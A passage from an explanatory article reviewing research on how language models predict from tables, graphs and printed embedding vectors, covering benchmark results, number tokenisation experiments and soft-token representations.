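| Average AUC | GPT-4o-mini, 0 labels | TabPFN-3 Plus, 16 labels | CatBoost, 32 labels |
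|---|---|---|---|
| Whole table | 0.677 | 0.733 | 0.733 (six datasets) |
| Text only | 0.687 | 0.542 | 0.549 |
| Without the text | 0.640 | 0.665 | 0.670 |

The paper's abstract states that zero-shot language models beat 16-label TabPFN on data with free text, but this holds only for tables made up entirely of text, which TabPFN handles poorly. TabPFN leads on whole tables, but only because of one odd dataset, student feedback on online teaching, where it scores 0.997 on the whole table and no better than chance on either half. Without that dataset, TabPFN averages 0.695 and GPT-4o-mini averages 0.697.

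With the text removed, CatBoost trained on just 32 labels beat zero-shot GPT-4o-mini, scoring 0.670 against 0.640. With 16 labels, CatBoost scored 0.605.

### Does the format matter?

The format of the data matters less than the feature names do. Grushina and colleagues compared a plain "feature = value" list, a Markdown table and an HTML table, plus versions of the first two with the names masked by placeholders. On the 24 established datasets, GPT-4o-mini did best on average with Markdown, while Qwen3-14B did best with HTML and the plain list, with unmasked Markdown well behind both. The masked formats came last for both models. These are average ranks, so they don't show how much accuracy a user would lose by choosing a worse format.

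Hegselmann and colleagues found the same for T0. With no labelled rows, T0 predicted better from full sentences than from a list, perhaps because sentences look more like its training text, but eight labelled rows were enough to erase the difference. Predictions were worse when another language model wrote the sentences. GPT-3 added remarks to some rows, including "this car is a good choice", and the language models sometimes left columns out.

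Elaborate pipelines haven't helped much either. FeatLLM, in which a language model proposes rules that a small classifier then combines, scored 0.703 on the established datasets with no labels, while prompting GPT-4o-mini directly scored 0.728. A method that asks the language model to write a decision tree scored 0.594.

### Accuracy, size and reasoning

AUC is kind to language models, because it only looks at the order of the scores. Accuracy also depends on where the model draws the line between "Yes" and "No", and a model that has seen no labels doesn't know how common the positive class is. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TabXLLM*, measured accuracy on 53 classification datasets and found a much larger deficit:

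| Accuracy | 0 labels | 32 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.577 | 0.611 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.587 | 0.597 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (685B) | 0.531 | 0.590 |
| XGBoost | – | 0.722 |
| CatBoost | – | 0.740 |

TabLens also tests Qwen3-8B, which reached an AUC of 0.780 with 32 examples, only 0.034 below TabPFN. In Cai and colleagues' test, it trails CatBoost by 13 percentage points. The datasets differ, so the choice of metric may not fully explain why the second gap is larger. Still, anyone who needs the model to make decisions, not just rank cases, should expect the larger gap.

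Using a larger model doesn't close the gap. Qwen3-235B has about 30 times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B but is slightly less accurate with 32 examples. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, does no better. This is only weak evidence about reasoning, because R1 differs from the Qwen models in many other ways. A proper test would compare the same model with and without reasoning. The evidence on instruction tuning is even weaker, since neither TabLens nor *TabXLLM* compares a model with and without it.

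Training on tables helps. Cai and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-8B on tables by reinforcement learning, still giving it every number as text. They rewarded correct predictions and shuffled the columns so that the model would not depend on their order. On tables it had never seen, its zero-shot accuracy was 0.702, and 32 examples raised this to 0.754, above CatBoost's.

Few results exist for the strongest current models, and they don't suggest that the problem has gone away. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than classical methods in Garnelo and Czarnecki's experiments. In *VRLLM*, Visa's researchers gave frontier models 10,000 card transactions with no examples and asked them to find members of a very rare class. At the false-alarm rate Visa allows, every model found 0.00% of them. In the main test, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned on billions of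 rows found 38.3%, and XGBoost found 6.5%. Those rows mix numbers with merchant names and other words, and the researchers handicapped XGBoost by giving it every category as an arbitrary whole number. The fine-tuned model beat Visa's own production system by less than a percentage point.

### Predicting a number

The most striking evidence in favour of prompting comes from regression, which means predicting a quantity such as a price. In 2024, Vacareanu and colleagues reported that GPT-4 and Claude 3 could match or beat random forests and gradient boosting when the prompt contained only example inputs and outputs. Their data came from mathematical formulas, including a non-linear one with four inputs. The models had no column names, so they must have inferred the relationship from the written-out numbers, which is strong evidence that they can use digits in a prompt.

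This success hasn't carried over to ordinary tables. Cai and colleagues tested models on 21 real regression datasets and measured their average error after rescaling. With 32 examples in the prompt, the best general language model had an error of 0.196 and Qwen3-8B had 0.217, compared with 0.174 for XGBoost, 0.119 for CatBoost and 0.112 for TabPFN. The examples helped Qwen3-8B only a little, since its error without them was 0.241. A later version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1.068 with examples and 2.344 without, probably because a few answers were wildly wrong. Cai and colleagues' own model, which they had trained on tables, had an error of 0.111.

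### Clinical data

One way to use a language model for medical prediction is to write a patient's record out as text, take the model's internal vector for that text, and train an ordinary classifier on the vector. In 2024, *When Raw Data Prevails* compared such vectors with the raw measurements as inputs to XGBoost and similar methods for predicting diagnoses, length of hospital stay and death. The raw measurements generally gave better predictions, though the vectors came reasonably close.

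*Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025) reports more favourable results. General-purpose models turned whole patient histories into useful vectors that retained information from laboratory values in the text. But a full history also contains diagnoses and procedures, whose names a language model can interpret, so this result is weaker evidence about numbers than the comparison with raw measurements. The insurance claims that Hegselmann and colleagues tested have the same limitation. T0 predicted death, surgery and hospital admission with zero-shot AUCs of about 0.7, but its prompts listed conditions and visits with hardly any measurements. Logistic regression had overtaken T0 on two of the three tasks once 64 labelled patients were available for training, and on the third once there were 256.

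Wording also affects how accurately models answer questions about clinical numbers. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) tested ten open models on questions about measurements in patient records. Abbreviating the measurement names lowered accuracy in eight of them, and so did leaving out the units. Gemma fell from 43.8% to 33.3% with abbreviations, and to 30.8% with abbreviations and no units. Two models with further training on medical text did worse than their ordinary versions on the original questions. MedGemma, the medical version of Gemma, got 21.9% right, half of Gemma's score, and a medical version of Phi-3.5-mini got 26.4%, compared with 59.7% for the ordinary version.

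## Is the splitting of numbers the cause?

Garnelo and Czarnecki ran the most direct test of the tokenisation explanation in August 2026, when they compared five possible reasons why Claude Opus 4.6 predicts badly from tables. They rejected four, including tokenisation, and kept only the number of columns. But their experiment rules out only one version of the tokenisation explanation, that numbers have too many digits. Other studies provide stronger evidence against splitting as the cause, because some models predict badly even when every value is a single token, and others predict well from split numbers after more training.

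### How they tested Claude

Garnelo and Czarnecki sent Claude each table in one message, as CSV files containing the training rows, their labels and the rows to classify. Claude had no tools and could not run code. They told it to analyse the data and end with a list of predictions, so it could reason in writing first, within limits of 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds. The paper gives no setting for extended reasoning. The column headers were just 0, 1, 2 and so on, so Claude could not use informative names such as "glucose".

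They started with 19 small datasets, 17 of them from public collections and two synthetic, and split each into training and test rows in 25 different ways. Eight classical methods saw the same splits. To average over datasets, they rescaled accuracy:

```
score = (accuracy − majority) / (best − majority)
```

Here "majority" is the accuracy of always predicting the most common class, and "best" is the accuracy of the best classical method on the original data. If these are 50% and 90%, an accuracy of 70% scores 0.5. On the 11 retained datasets, Claude averaged 0.42, with a raw accuracy of 64%.

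### Which datasets did Claude already know?

They dropped eight datasets, four because Claude seemed to have memorised the answers and four because no classical method beat always guessing the most common class. The memorisation test removes every row of one class from the training data, then asks for predictions on those rows. In the iris dataset, a model would see two species of flower and have to classify the third. A classical method can only give labels it has seen, so it always scores zero. Claude recovered the missing labels almost perfectly for iris and breast cancer, and to a large extent for wine and banknotes.

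Memorization is a likely explanation for such famous tables, but the test doesn't prove it. Unlike a classical method, a language model can give a label that is absent from the training data. The prompt printed in the paper mentions classes 0 and 1 and describes labels as whole numbers starting from 0. If every training label is 0 and the new rows look quite different, 1 is a reasonable guess even for a model that hasn't memorized the table. The test may have removed some tables because their classes are easy to tell apart. This matters most for the breast cancer table, which has 30 columns, because real success on it would count against the paper's main conclusion.

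### The five experiments

| Proposed cause | What they changed | Effect on Claude's score |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping classes | Moved one class away from the others in five steps | Small rise (slope 0.089) |
| CSV format hides the columns | Added the correct answer as an extra column | Near-perfect at most widths, up to 60 columns |
| Long numbers | Rounded to 1, 4 or 8 decimals | None (r = −0.02) |
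| Too many rows per request | Split the test rows over 2 or 4 requests | None (0.42, 0.41 and 0.41) |
| Too many columns | Replaced the columns with 1 to 60 random mixtures of them | Fell by 0.009 per column |

The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means no straight-line trend.

Separating the classes helped Claude less than it helped any other method. Logistic regression had a slope of 0.368. At the last step, every classical method succeeded, while Claude was about 40% of the way from guessing to full accuracy. But Garnelo and Czarnecki moved the class along a line that runs through all the columns. A model has to combine columns to use the gap, so this experiment also tests how well Claude handles many columns.

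In the format experiment, Claude had to find the column that matched the training labels and copy it for the new rows. It could evidently follow a column through CSV text, but copying a 0 or a 1 requires no sense of size, so this is little evidence of whether Claude can use decimals. *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* (2026) reports a similar result on format from a separate benchmark, where writing the data as key-value pairs changed the error by a median of only 0.003.

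### Adding columns

A random projection replaces a table's columns with new ones, each a randomly weighted sum of all the originals. For the diabetes patient, one new column might be 0.3 times glucose plus 0.8 times body mass index, and so on for the other columns. Garnelo and Czarnecki made versions of each dataset with 1, 2, 4, 8 or more new columns, up to the original number. Every classical method stayed level or improved as the number of columns grew, because more columns preserve more of the original data. Claude got worse, and from about 16 columns it did no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common class.

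A second, cleaner version of the experiment spread two-column synthetic datasets over 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 columns, so the extra columns added no information. The classical methods again stayed level or improved, while Claude's score fell quickly. Almost any two of the 64 columns would have been enough to reconstruct the original data, so Claude could have ignored the other 62 and lost very little. Its failure therefore can't come from a need to combine 64 numbers. It may come from not recognising which numbers it could ignore.

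### What does Claude do when it succeeds?

Garnelo and Czarnecki tested how Claude predicts from two columns by giving it 60 labelled points from each of 20 synthetic patterns, such as spirals and checkerboards, and having it label a grid of 400 new points. The closest classical match was a Gaussian process, which here predicts each point mainly from nearby labelled points and agreed with Claude on 91.6% of the grid. Copying the label of the nearest labelled point agreed on 91.0%. When they repeated the experiment with Qwen3-235B, its closest matches also relied on distance between points.

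However, Claude sometimes failed with two columns. In a separate run on the same 20 patterns, Claude had to explain its rule as well as predict. Both the predictions and the rule fitted the pattern in six cases, only the predictions did in four, and neither did in ten.

On the real tables, none of 252 versions of classical methods agreed with Claude on more than 64.8% of predictions. Garnelo and Czarnecki then imitated a normal classifier that guesses more often on wider tables, by replacing some of each method's predictions with the most common class. This raised agreement by at most 0.64 percentage points. They conclude that Claude's method on wide tables is unknown.

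The contrast with two dimensions is partly an artefact of how they collected the answers. For the grids, they took the majority of ten answers per point, which removes much of the randomness in Claude's output. For the real tables, they used single answers at the default sampling temperature, and they don't report how often Claude gave the same answer when a question was repeated. If its answers often varied, no classical method could match them closely. They also didn't test guesses spread randomly over the classes.

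### Who ran the study, and has anyone repeated it?

Garnelo works for Fundamental Technologies, a company that builds tabular foundation models. Both researchers wrote the company's whitepaper, *Developing Foundation Models for Real-World Tabular Data*, and their study cites it when recommending purpose-built tabular models. The company benefits if language models are bad at tables, whichever of the five explanations is right, so this interest gives more reason to question the recommendation than the conclusion about tokenisation.

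There appears to be no published replication on a newer model. Only Claude Opus 4.6 was tested in all five experiments, and Qwen3 was tested only on the two-column patterns. In *Why are LLMs missing on Tabular Benchmark Leaderboards?*, Çelik and Purucker write that nobody has exhaustive benchmark results for language models on tables. They blame the expense, the risk of memorised data and a lack of promising results. They too have an interest, as they work for Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN.

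### What rounding leaves open

Rounding shortens the prompt. If Claude groups digits in threes, 0.73124567 takes five tokens, 0.7312 takes four and 0.7 takes three. Prompts in the rounding experiment averaged 17,600 tokens, compared with 32,800 in the column-copying experiment on the same 11 datasets. The classical methods scored the same at one decimal as at eight, so rounding removed little useful information. If long strings of digits were the main obstacle, Claude should have improved.

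The test is weaker than it looks because at least two of the datasets, Balance Scale and Dermatology, consist of small whole numbers that rounding leaves unchanged. More importantly, even a rounded value like "0.7" is still three tokens, each with its own learned vector. The experiment is therefore evidence against excess decimals as the cause. It doesn't test whether the lack of order among number tokens causes the problem, and it only partly tests whether splitting a value across several tokens does.

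The column experiments have a related problem because the number of columns and the number of digit tokens increase together, and either could cause the decline. Garnelo and Czarnecki estimate that each value takes about eight tokens, so a row grows from about 16 tokens with two columns to about 512 with 64. Rounding the numbers at each width would help separate the two effects. If Claude could then handle 32 columns instead of 16, the number of tokens would be at least part of the cause. But the rounding experiment kept every table at its original width.

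A more direct test would give a model the same values in vector form, but Claude's text interface doesn't allow that. Xu and colleagues at Meta did something similar when they replaced tokenised prices with vectors built from waves.

### One token per number

Another way to test whether splitting numbers causes the harm is to write every value as a number that the tokeniser keeps whole. *MachineLearningLM* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this, but to save space in the prompt. It rescaled each column to an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 120, then rounded each value to a whole number from 0 to 999. A reading one standard deviation above average becomes 620, which is one token under OpenAI's three-digit rule but three tokens in Qwen2.5.

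They also trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B further on about 3 million synthetic tables, written out as text in this format. These are average accuracies, in per cent, on real datasets without column names:

| Labelled rows | GPT-5-mini | o3-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, trained further | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57.8 | 57.0 | 51.8 | 58.4 | 59.1 |
| 32 | 60.2 | 59.0 | 55.6 | 66.7 | 68.0 |
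| 128 | 61.0 | 58.4 | 58.6 | 72.0 | 74.3 |
| 512 | 62.5 | 58.8 | 60.1 | 75.3 | 77.7 |

The failure can occur without split numbers. GPT-5-mini's numbers were not split, but it gained less than 5 points from 504 extra examples, while a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, gained almost 19. Splitting is also not enough to cause the failure, because the further-trained Qwen model still read every three-digit value as three tokens and came within 2.4 points of the random forest.

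Dong and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds small trainable matrices to a network. They added these matrices only to the layers after the embedding lookup, so training did not change the vectors for the digits. Those vectors must already have contained enough information for the 75.3% accuracy reached after training, and the later layers failed to use it before fine-tuning. This fits the finding by Kadlčík and colleagues that probes can read a number's exact value from its embedding.

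The same pattern appears at a much larger scale in *VRLLM*, the Visa study in which a fine-tuned Llama model beat boosted trees on card transactions. Each row has hundreds of features, the tokeniser splits 3125 into "312" and "5", and the researchers froze the embeddings. They suggest the model could learn how values relate because the numeric features have relatively few distinct values, so each value appears often in billions of rows. A table of precise measurements might be harder to learn from because its values would repeat less often.

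How hard a dataset is for a language model seems to depend on how the model has to combine the columns, as well as on how many there are. On Waveform, which has at least 21 numeric columns and three equally common classes, GPT-5-mini got 32.4% right with 512 examples, which is no better than guessing. The further-trained Qwen model got 84.0%. But on TwoNorm, which has 20 columns, o3-mini got 96.0% with just 32 examples, compared with 88.8% for the random forest. In TwoNorm, every column tends to be higher in one class than in the other, so adding up a row's values is enough to classify it.

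More examples can also hurt. GPT-5-mini scored 44.2% on Waveform with 32 examples but 32.4% with more. On the diabetes data, it fell from 69.5% with 32 examples to 62.3% with 512, although some of that drop may be chance because there were only about 150 test patients. Garnelo and Czarnecki varied the number of rows to classify but never the number of training rows, so their five hypotheses don't cover this problem.

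Uneven attention could explain some of the harm. *Robustness is Important* (2025) reports that language models change their predictions when irrelevant details, such as variable names, change. An open model gave more attention to examples in certain positions in the prompt, even though their order should not matter. A model with this flaw would use the examples badly even if it represented every number in them correctly. TabPFN was also sensitive to irrelevant changes, so this sensitivity isn't unique to text.

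### One vector per number

*Vector-ICL* (Zhuang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared digit tokens with a single vector for each number. Frozen language models had to work out √x · √y for ten-digit x and y from examples. The researchers encoded each number's ten digits as a list of 100 zeros and ones and trained a small projector to turn that list into one soft token. The models answered more accurately with these soft tokens than with written digits. This suggests that splitting a number into several tokens does harm when the number is very long, but the task has only two inputs, and the projector had already been trained to reconstruct and add numbers.

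Results for longer lists of numbers are less encouraging. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* compares single-digit tokens with BitToken, which gives each number one vector, under four training settings. A higher score means a more accurate answer:

| Task | Single digits | One vector per number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.59–0.80 | 0.90–0.99 |
| Sorting | 0.90–0.93 | 0.92–0.98 |
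| Mean of a list | 0.78–0.82 | 0.38–0.49 |

Of these tasks, taking a mean is the most like logistic regression, which also adds up contributions from many numbers. If models struggle with tables because each value is split into pieces, representing each value as a single vector should help most with the mean. But on that task, single vectors did far worse than digits. The models also had to write their answers as numbers, so the comparison doesn't measure reading alone.

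### Reading numbers and writing them

To separate the two, Baeumel and colleagues trained small networks on three-digit addition in September 2026 and varied the tokens of the question and the answer independently. In one condition, for example, the network read 347 and 231 as whole tokens but had to write the sum as separate digits, 5, 7 and 8. The networks had four layers and about 3.4 million parameters. Baeumel and colleagues trained 720 of them, with different random seeds and training settings, and reported the average accuracy of five of the best from each condition:

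| | Answer in digits | Answer as one token |
|---|---|---|
| **Question in digits** | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| **Question in whole-number tokens** | 0.986 | 0.853 |

They conclude that the effect comes from how the answer is split into tokens. A network that writes the answer digit by digit chooses among ten options at each step and gets separate feedback on each digit, while one that writes the whole number as a single token has to choose among 1,000 options at once. In the second case, training penalizes 577 as much as 12 when the answer is 578.

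The table doesn't support that conclusion. Changing the answer from digits to a single token lowers accuracy by 0.011 in the top row and 0.133 in the bottom row. Changing each number in the question from digits to a single token lowers it by 0.014 in the left column and 0.136 in the right. The two changes have nearly the same effect, and accuracy drops sharply only when both are made.

Those networks handled numbers with the last digit first, so that each carry was available when needed. Baeumel and colleagues repeated the experiment in normal order, and the four best networks per condition fit their explanation better. The accuracies they list average 1.00 for both conditions with digit answers. With one-token answers, they average 0.96 when the question is in digits and 0.90 when it is in whole numbers. In normal order, the answer's format matters more, but the question's format still makes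 a difference.

Their other evidence comes from training curves and probes. The curves for the two mixed conditions resemble those of the unmixed condition with the same answer format. However, these curves use a learning rate of 0.0001, which they describe as part of the best setting, while all ten mixed networks in the accuracy table used 0.001. The probes give clearer support. Just before the answer begins, a network that writes digits has computed only the first one, while a network that writes whole numbers has computed all three digits, whatever the question's format. The answer's format thus determines when the network computes each digit, which is separate from how often it gets the sum right.

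### Many numbers in, one label out

If splitting numbers affected only how a model writes them, it would make no difference to a "Yes" or "No" answer about diabetes. The closest equivalent in the addition experiment is the column with one-token answers, where the question's format had its largest effect. Splitting the question's numbers into digits helped there, raising the score from 0.853 to 0.989.

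This comparison supports few further conclusions, because addition requires every digit to be right, whereas a glucose reading of 123 means almost the same as 122. A classifier also chooses between two labels rather than 1,000 possible sums. Still, the result is no evidence that a model would predict diabetes better if its tokeniser stopped splitting numbers.

Tokenisation could still cause harm earlier, during pretraining, when a model learns to represent numbers partly by having to predict them. *MoMaTune* (2026) notes that the usual training penalty ignores place value. If the correct number is 0.427132, an error in the first decimal place and an error in the last each count as one wrong token, even though the first is far larger. A model trained this way may learn to recognise numbers exactly without learning that nearby numbers are similar, and that weakness would carry over to reading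 a table, even when the model only has to answer "Yes" or "No".

None of the experiments above tests this possibility at full scale, because commercial models use the same tokeniser for reading and writing. A proper test would require pretraining several language models that differ only in how they split numbers, then comparing them on tables. Hugging Face has trained models of this kind but reported only their arithmetic scores.

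## What happens when graphs and embedding vectors are written as text?

A user can describe a graph's nodes and edges in sentences, where any numbers are only labels. To write an embedding vector as text, the user has to print its coordinates, so the model has only those digits to work from. Language models struggle with both kinds of data, so splitting numbers into tokens can't be the whole problem.

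### One graph, many strings

A graph consists of nodes and of edges that link pairs of them. In a citation network, the nodes are papers and an edge joins each paper to one that it cites. Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi (2023), in *Talk Like a Graph*, compared nine ways of putting a graph into words. For a graph with four nodes and four edges, three of them look roughly like this:

```
adjacency:   (0, 1) (0, 2) (1, 2) (2, 3)
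incident:    Node 0 is connected to nodes 1, 2. Node 1 is connected to nodes 0, 2. …
friendship:  David and Mary are friends. David and John are friends. …
```

Writing a graph as text puts its edges in an order, which the graph itself doesn't have. These four edges can be listed in 24 orders, and either node of a pair can come first, so this one small graph has 24 × 2⁴ = 384 possible adjacency lists. A graph neural network, which computes a vector for each node by passing information along the edges, gives the same result for all of them. A language model may give different results, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The vectors for (0, 1), for example, can't reflect an edge further down the list.

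The text also grows with the number of edges, which usually rises faster than the number of nodes. In *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) took graphs of 8 to 160 nodes from real networks such as flight routes and Wikipedia links. Their smallest group of graphs averages 12 nodes and 19 edges, and their largest 139 nodes and 408 edges. At about six tokens per edge, an adjacency list would grow from roughly 110 tokens to 2,450. That fits easily in current models' context windows, but the few edges needed to answer a question may be anywhere in the list.

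### How much the wording mattered in 2023

Fatemi and colleagues gave the nine descriptions to PaLM 62B, a Google model, with no examples. These are its accuracies, in per cent, on four of their tasks:

| Format | List a node's neighbours | Count them | Is there an edge? | Is there a cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 53.8 | 25.0 | 39.6 | 68.8 |
| Adjacency | 19.8 | 12.4 | 45.8 | 71.6 |
| Friendship | 4.0 | 11.2 | 46.6 | 82.0 |
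| Always the commoner answer | – | – | 54.0 | 82.0 |

The incident format lists all of a node's neighbours in one sentence, so the model can almost copy the answer. But it ranked last of the nine formats on both yes-or-no questions, where no format did clearly better than always giving the more common answer.

PaLM seems to have done something close to that. It was right about cycles in 91.7% of complete graphs, where every pair of nodes has an edge, but in only 5.9% of path graphs, which are single lines and never contain a cycle. Fatemi and colleagues also asked which nodes had no edge to a given node. The text never states this outright, and PaLM was right 0.5% of the time.

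Writing the nodes as digits didn't stop PaLM from counting neighbours. With worked examples in the prompt, it counted correctly 75.0% of the time in the incident format and 71.2% in the adjacency format, both of which number the nodes. None of the seven formats with names or letters got above 17.8%. The formats also word the edges differently, so the numbering may not explain the whole gap. The node numbers are only labels, so the model doesn't need to know that 12 is close to 13 to read the graph.

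### Do newer models do better?

Large language models can solve problems about small graphs written as text. Zhang and colleagues set nine tasks, such as finding the two nodes that are furthest apart, and scored each model on the answer it gave most often over several attempts. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B averaged 0.97 on graphs of 31 to 50 nodes. Larger graphs are much harder. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.49 on graphs of that size to 0.14 on graphs of 121 to 160 nodes, where most models got fewer than half the problems right. Accuracy also fell when the researchers kept a graph fixed and only made its description wordier, so the text is part of the difficulty.

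Unlike the table benchmarks, their results include a comparison of the same model with and without written reasoning. On graphs of 51 to 80 nodes, Qwen3-32B averaged about 0.43 with reasoning and 0.13 without. Reasoning doesn't remove the limit, though. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on finding a connection that takes hundreds of steps of search. o3 was right 10% of the time when the search had two branches, and never when it had more.

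Choosing a better format helps somewhat. *GTA* (2026) describes an agent that picks a representation to suit the graph and breaks the task into smaller ones. The agent, built on the small model Phi-4, beat plain Phi-4 on the harder tasks at every graph size. However, its accuracy still fell as the graphs grew, and more steeply than that of the reasoning model QwQ-32B.

The most informative recent test, *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026), uses hardly any numbers. It writes out citation networks as titles, authors and reference lists, and mixes them with unrelated text up to 200,000 tokens. It uses papers published from April 2026 onwards so that the models are unlikely to know the citations already. The models have to decide whether a chain of citations connects two papers, pick the one connected paper from a list, or count all the papers connected to a given one.

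Accuracy fell as the chains got longer. GPT-5.6-Sol dropped from 75% with chains of 8 papers to 54% with chains of 32, averaged over the three tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 83% or more up to 16 papers and then dropped to 59%. On yes-or-no questions with chains of 16 or 32, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than guessing, mostly because they answered "no". Four of the eight models never got a count right.

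Tran and Saparov then added the option "none of these", which was never correct, to the multiple-choice questions and changed nothing else. GPT-5.6-Luna's accuracy fell from 68% to 14% and Qwen3.5-35B's fell from 72% to 15%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's stayed at 97%. The two weaker models also wrote about half as much as before. They could evidently read the citations well enough to find the right paper, but stopped searching early when "none of these" was an option. Each setting had at most 100 questions, so small differences in this study mean little, but these drops are far too large to be due to chance.

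Strong models can search very long graphs when instructed to. In GraphWalks, an OpenAI test, the model must start at one node and work outwards through its neighbours. Agentpedia, drawing on Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 on prompts of 256,000 tokens and 79.4 on prompts of a million. Because GraphWalks prescribes the search, a model should be less likely to stop early than in *GraphNIAH*.

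Some systems, such as G-Retriever, add trained graph tokens to a graph's text description. Any benefit from these tokens can't come from repairing numbers split by the tokenizer, because numbers are only a small part of the description.

### Coordinates have no names

An embedding vector printed as text is harder for a model to use than the columns of a table. The models in TabLens relied heavily on column names such as "glucose", but the coordinates of an embedding vector have no names, so a model has only the numbers to work with.

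It has no fixed meaning either. Programs usually compare embedding vectors by their distances or their dot products (multiply matching coordinates and add up the results), and neither changes if all the vectors rotate together. In two dimensions:

```
before:                u = (1, 0)    v = (0.8, 0.6)     u·v = 0.8
after a quarter turn:  u = (0, 1)    v = (−0.6, 0.8)    u·v = 0.8
```

Every coordinate has changed, but the two items are exactly as similar as before. Two training runs of the same encoder can therefore give one molecule quite different but equally good coordinates. By contrast, a glucose reading of 122 mg/dl means the same thing in every hospital.

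Pretraining doesn't help with this, because very few web pages contain printed embedding vectors, and fewer still explain them. A model has to work out what the coordinates mean from the labelled examples in the prompt. The input is in effect a table with many unnamed columns, the kind that Claude Opus 4.6 handled badly.

### Molecules as twenty numbers

*Can LLMs Reason Over Non-Text Modalities in a Training-Free Manner?* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compares vectors written as text with vectors placed directly in the model's input. The approach is called In-Context Representation Learning. A chemistry model named Uni-Mol computes a vector for each molecule. Llama 3.1 70B, with its weights frozen, receives 20 molecules with their measured values and predicts the values for new ones.

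For the text version, they shortened each vector to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most, and printed those numbers in the prompt. For the direct version, they turned each vector into a single soft token without training anything. They tried four ways of doing this:

- *Zero-padding* adds zeros until the vector is as long as a token embedding.
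- *Random projection* multiplies the vector by random weights.
- *Two alignment methods* start from a random projection, then shift and stretch each coordinate to resemble real token embeddings. One imitates the embeddings of the molecule's text notation, and the other imitates those of the 20 printed numbers.

As a control, they gave each molecule a vector of random noise. They also tested the ordinary text notation for molecules, SMILES, in which ethanol is "CCO". The table gives the root-mean-square error, where lower is better:

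| Dataset | SMILES | 20 printed numbers | Best untrained soft token | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESOL (solubility) | 1.16 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.41 |
| Caco2 (passage through gut cells) | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 1.03 |
| AqSolDB (solubility) | 1.92 | 2.91 | 3.25 | 3.95 |
| LD50 (toxicity) | 0.99 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| AstraZeneca (solubility in fat) | 1.37 | 1.39 | 1.46 | 1.50 |

The printed numbers beat the best soft token on every dataset except Caco2, even though that soft token was the best of four methods, chosen after the results were known. They also beat SMILES on ESOL and came close to it on LD50 and AstraZeneca. None of these errors is small. ESOL measures solubility in powers of ten, so an error of 1.11 means being off by a factor of about 13, while the best purpose-trained model in the paper's comparison reached 0.48, a factor of 3. Zhang and colleagues ran each method with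 ten random seeds and averaged only the best three, which lowers the reported errors for every method.

The errors make the printed numbers look more useful than they are. A model that always guesses something near the average gets a moderate error without telling one molecule from another. The correlation between predicted and measured values exposes this, because it is near zero for such guesses:

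| Dataset | SMILES | 20 printed numbers | Best untrained soft token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESOL | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Caco2 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| AqSolDB | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| LD50 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| AstraZeneca | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

By this measure, SMILES scores highest on all five datasets, and the printed numbers score higher than the soft tokens on only two. On AstraZeneca, neither kind of vector gave Llama useful information, since random noise also had a correlation of 0.05. Zhang and colleagues warn against concluding from a lower error that the printed numbers are better than SMILES.

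Whether printing or injecting a vector works better therefore depends on the measure. On both measures, skipping the tokeniser achieves little by itself. Zero-padding and random projection do only that. Neither had a lower error than random noise on any dataset, and their correlations were hardly better than those of noise. The soft tokens became somewhat useful only after Zhang and colleagues adjusted them to resemble token embeddings.

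One reason is that the vectors for different molecules were very similar. In two examples printed in the paper, both using random projection, Llama gave the same three answers for entirely different sets of three molecules. The soft tokens that beat written digits in *Vector-ICL* had gone through a trained projector, so training may explain the difference.

Zhang and colleagues also gave Llama the vectors alongside SMILES. On ESOL, the correlation rose from 0.465 to 0.542 with one of the aligned soft tokens, a gain of about 16.6%. But random noise raised it to 0.540, so hardly any of that gain can come from chemical information in the vector. The researchers suggest that the extra position works like a pause, giving the network more computation before it answers. Adding the vectors to SMILES as text lowered the correlation on all five datasets.

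### Turning a vector into words

A third option is to translate a node's vector into ordinary words instead of digits or soft tokens. *Quantizing Text-attributed Graphs for Semantic-Structural Integration* (Bo, Wu and Fang, 2025) uses a graph neural network to combine the node's own text with information from its neighbours. The method then compares the resulting vector with the vectors of 15,062 entries from Llama 2's vocabulary and puts the closest 13 entries in the prompt. Because these entries are plain text, the method also works with models that users can reach only through a text interface, such as GPT-4o.

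For a paper about "oracles" and the "isomorphism conjecture", the text alone gave words like "isomorphism" and "oracle". Adding the neighbours gave a list that began "complexity, algebraic, computation", which fits the paper's category, computational complexity, much better.

Bo and colleagues had Llama 3 8B sort research papers from the ogbn-arxiv dataset into five categories, with five labelled examples of each. It got 71.6% right from the words and 54.7% from the papers' own text, shortened to fit the prompt. But on PubMed, a set of medical papers, it got 54.5% right from the words and 85.0% from the text. A linear classifier trained on the same kind of vectors, without a language model, was more accurate than Llama with the words on all seven datasets, and got 83.0% right on ogbn-arxiv.

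## What is a soft prompt, and how does it carry data?

A soft prompt is one or more soft tokens that steer a language model's answers. Researchers developed soft prompts in 2021 as a substitute for fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. Those early prompts were the same for every example, so they couldn't carry an individual patient's glucose reading. Later systems compute the soft tokens from each example, so the tokens can carry that example's data.

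### Prompts learned by gradient descent

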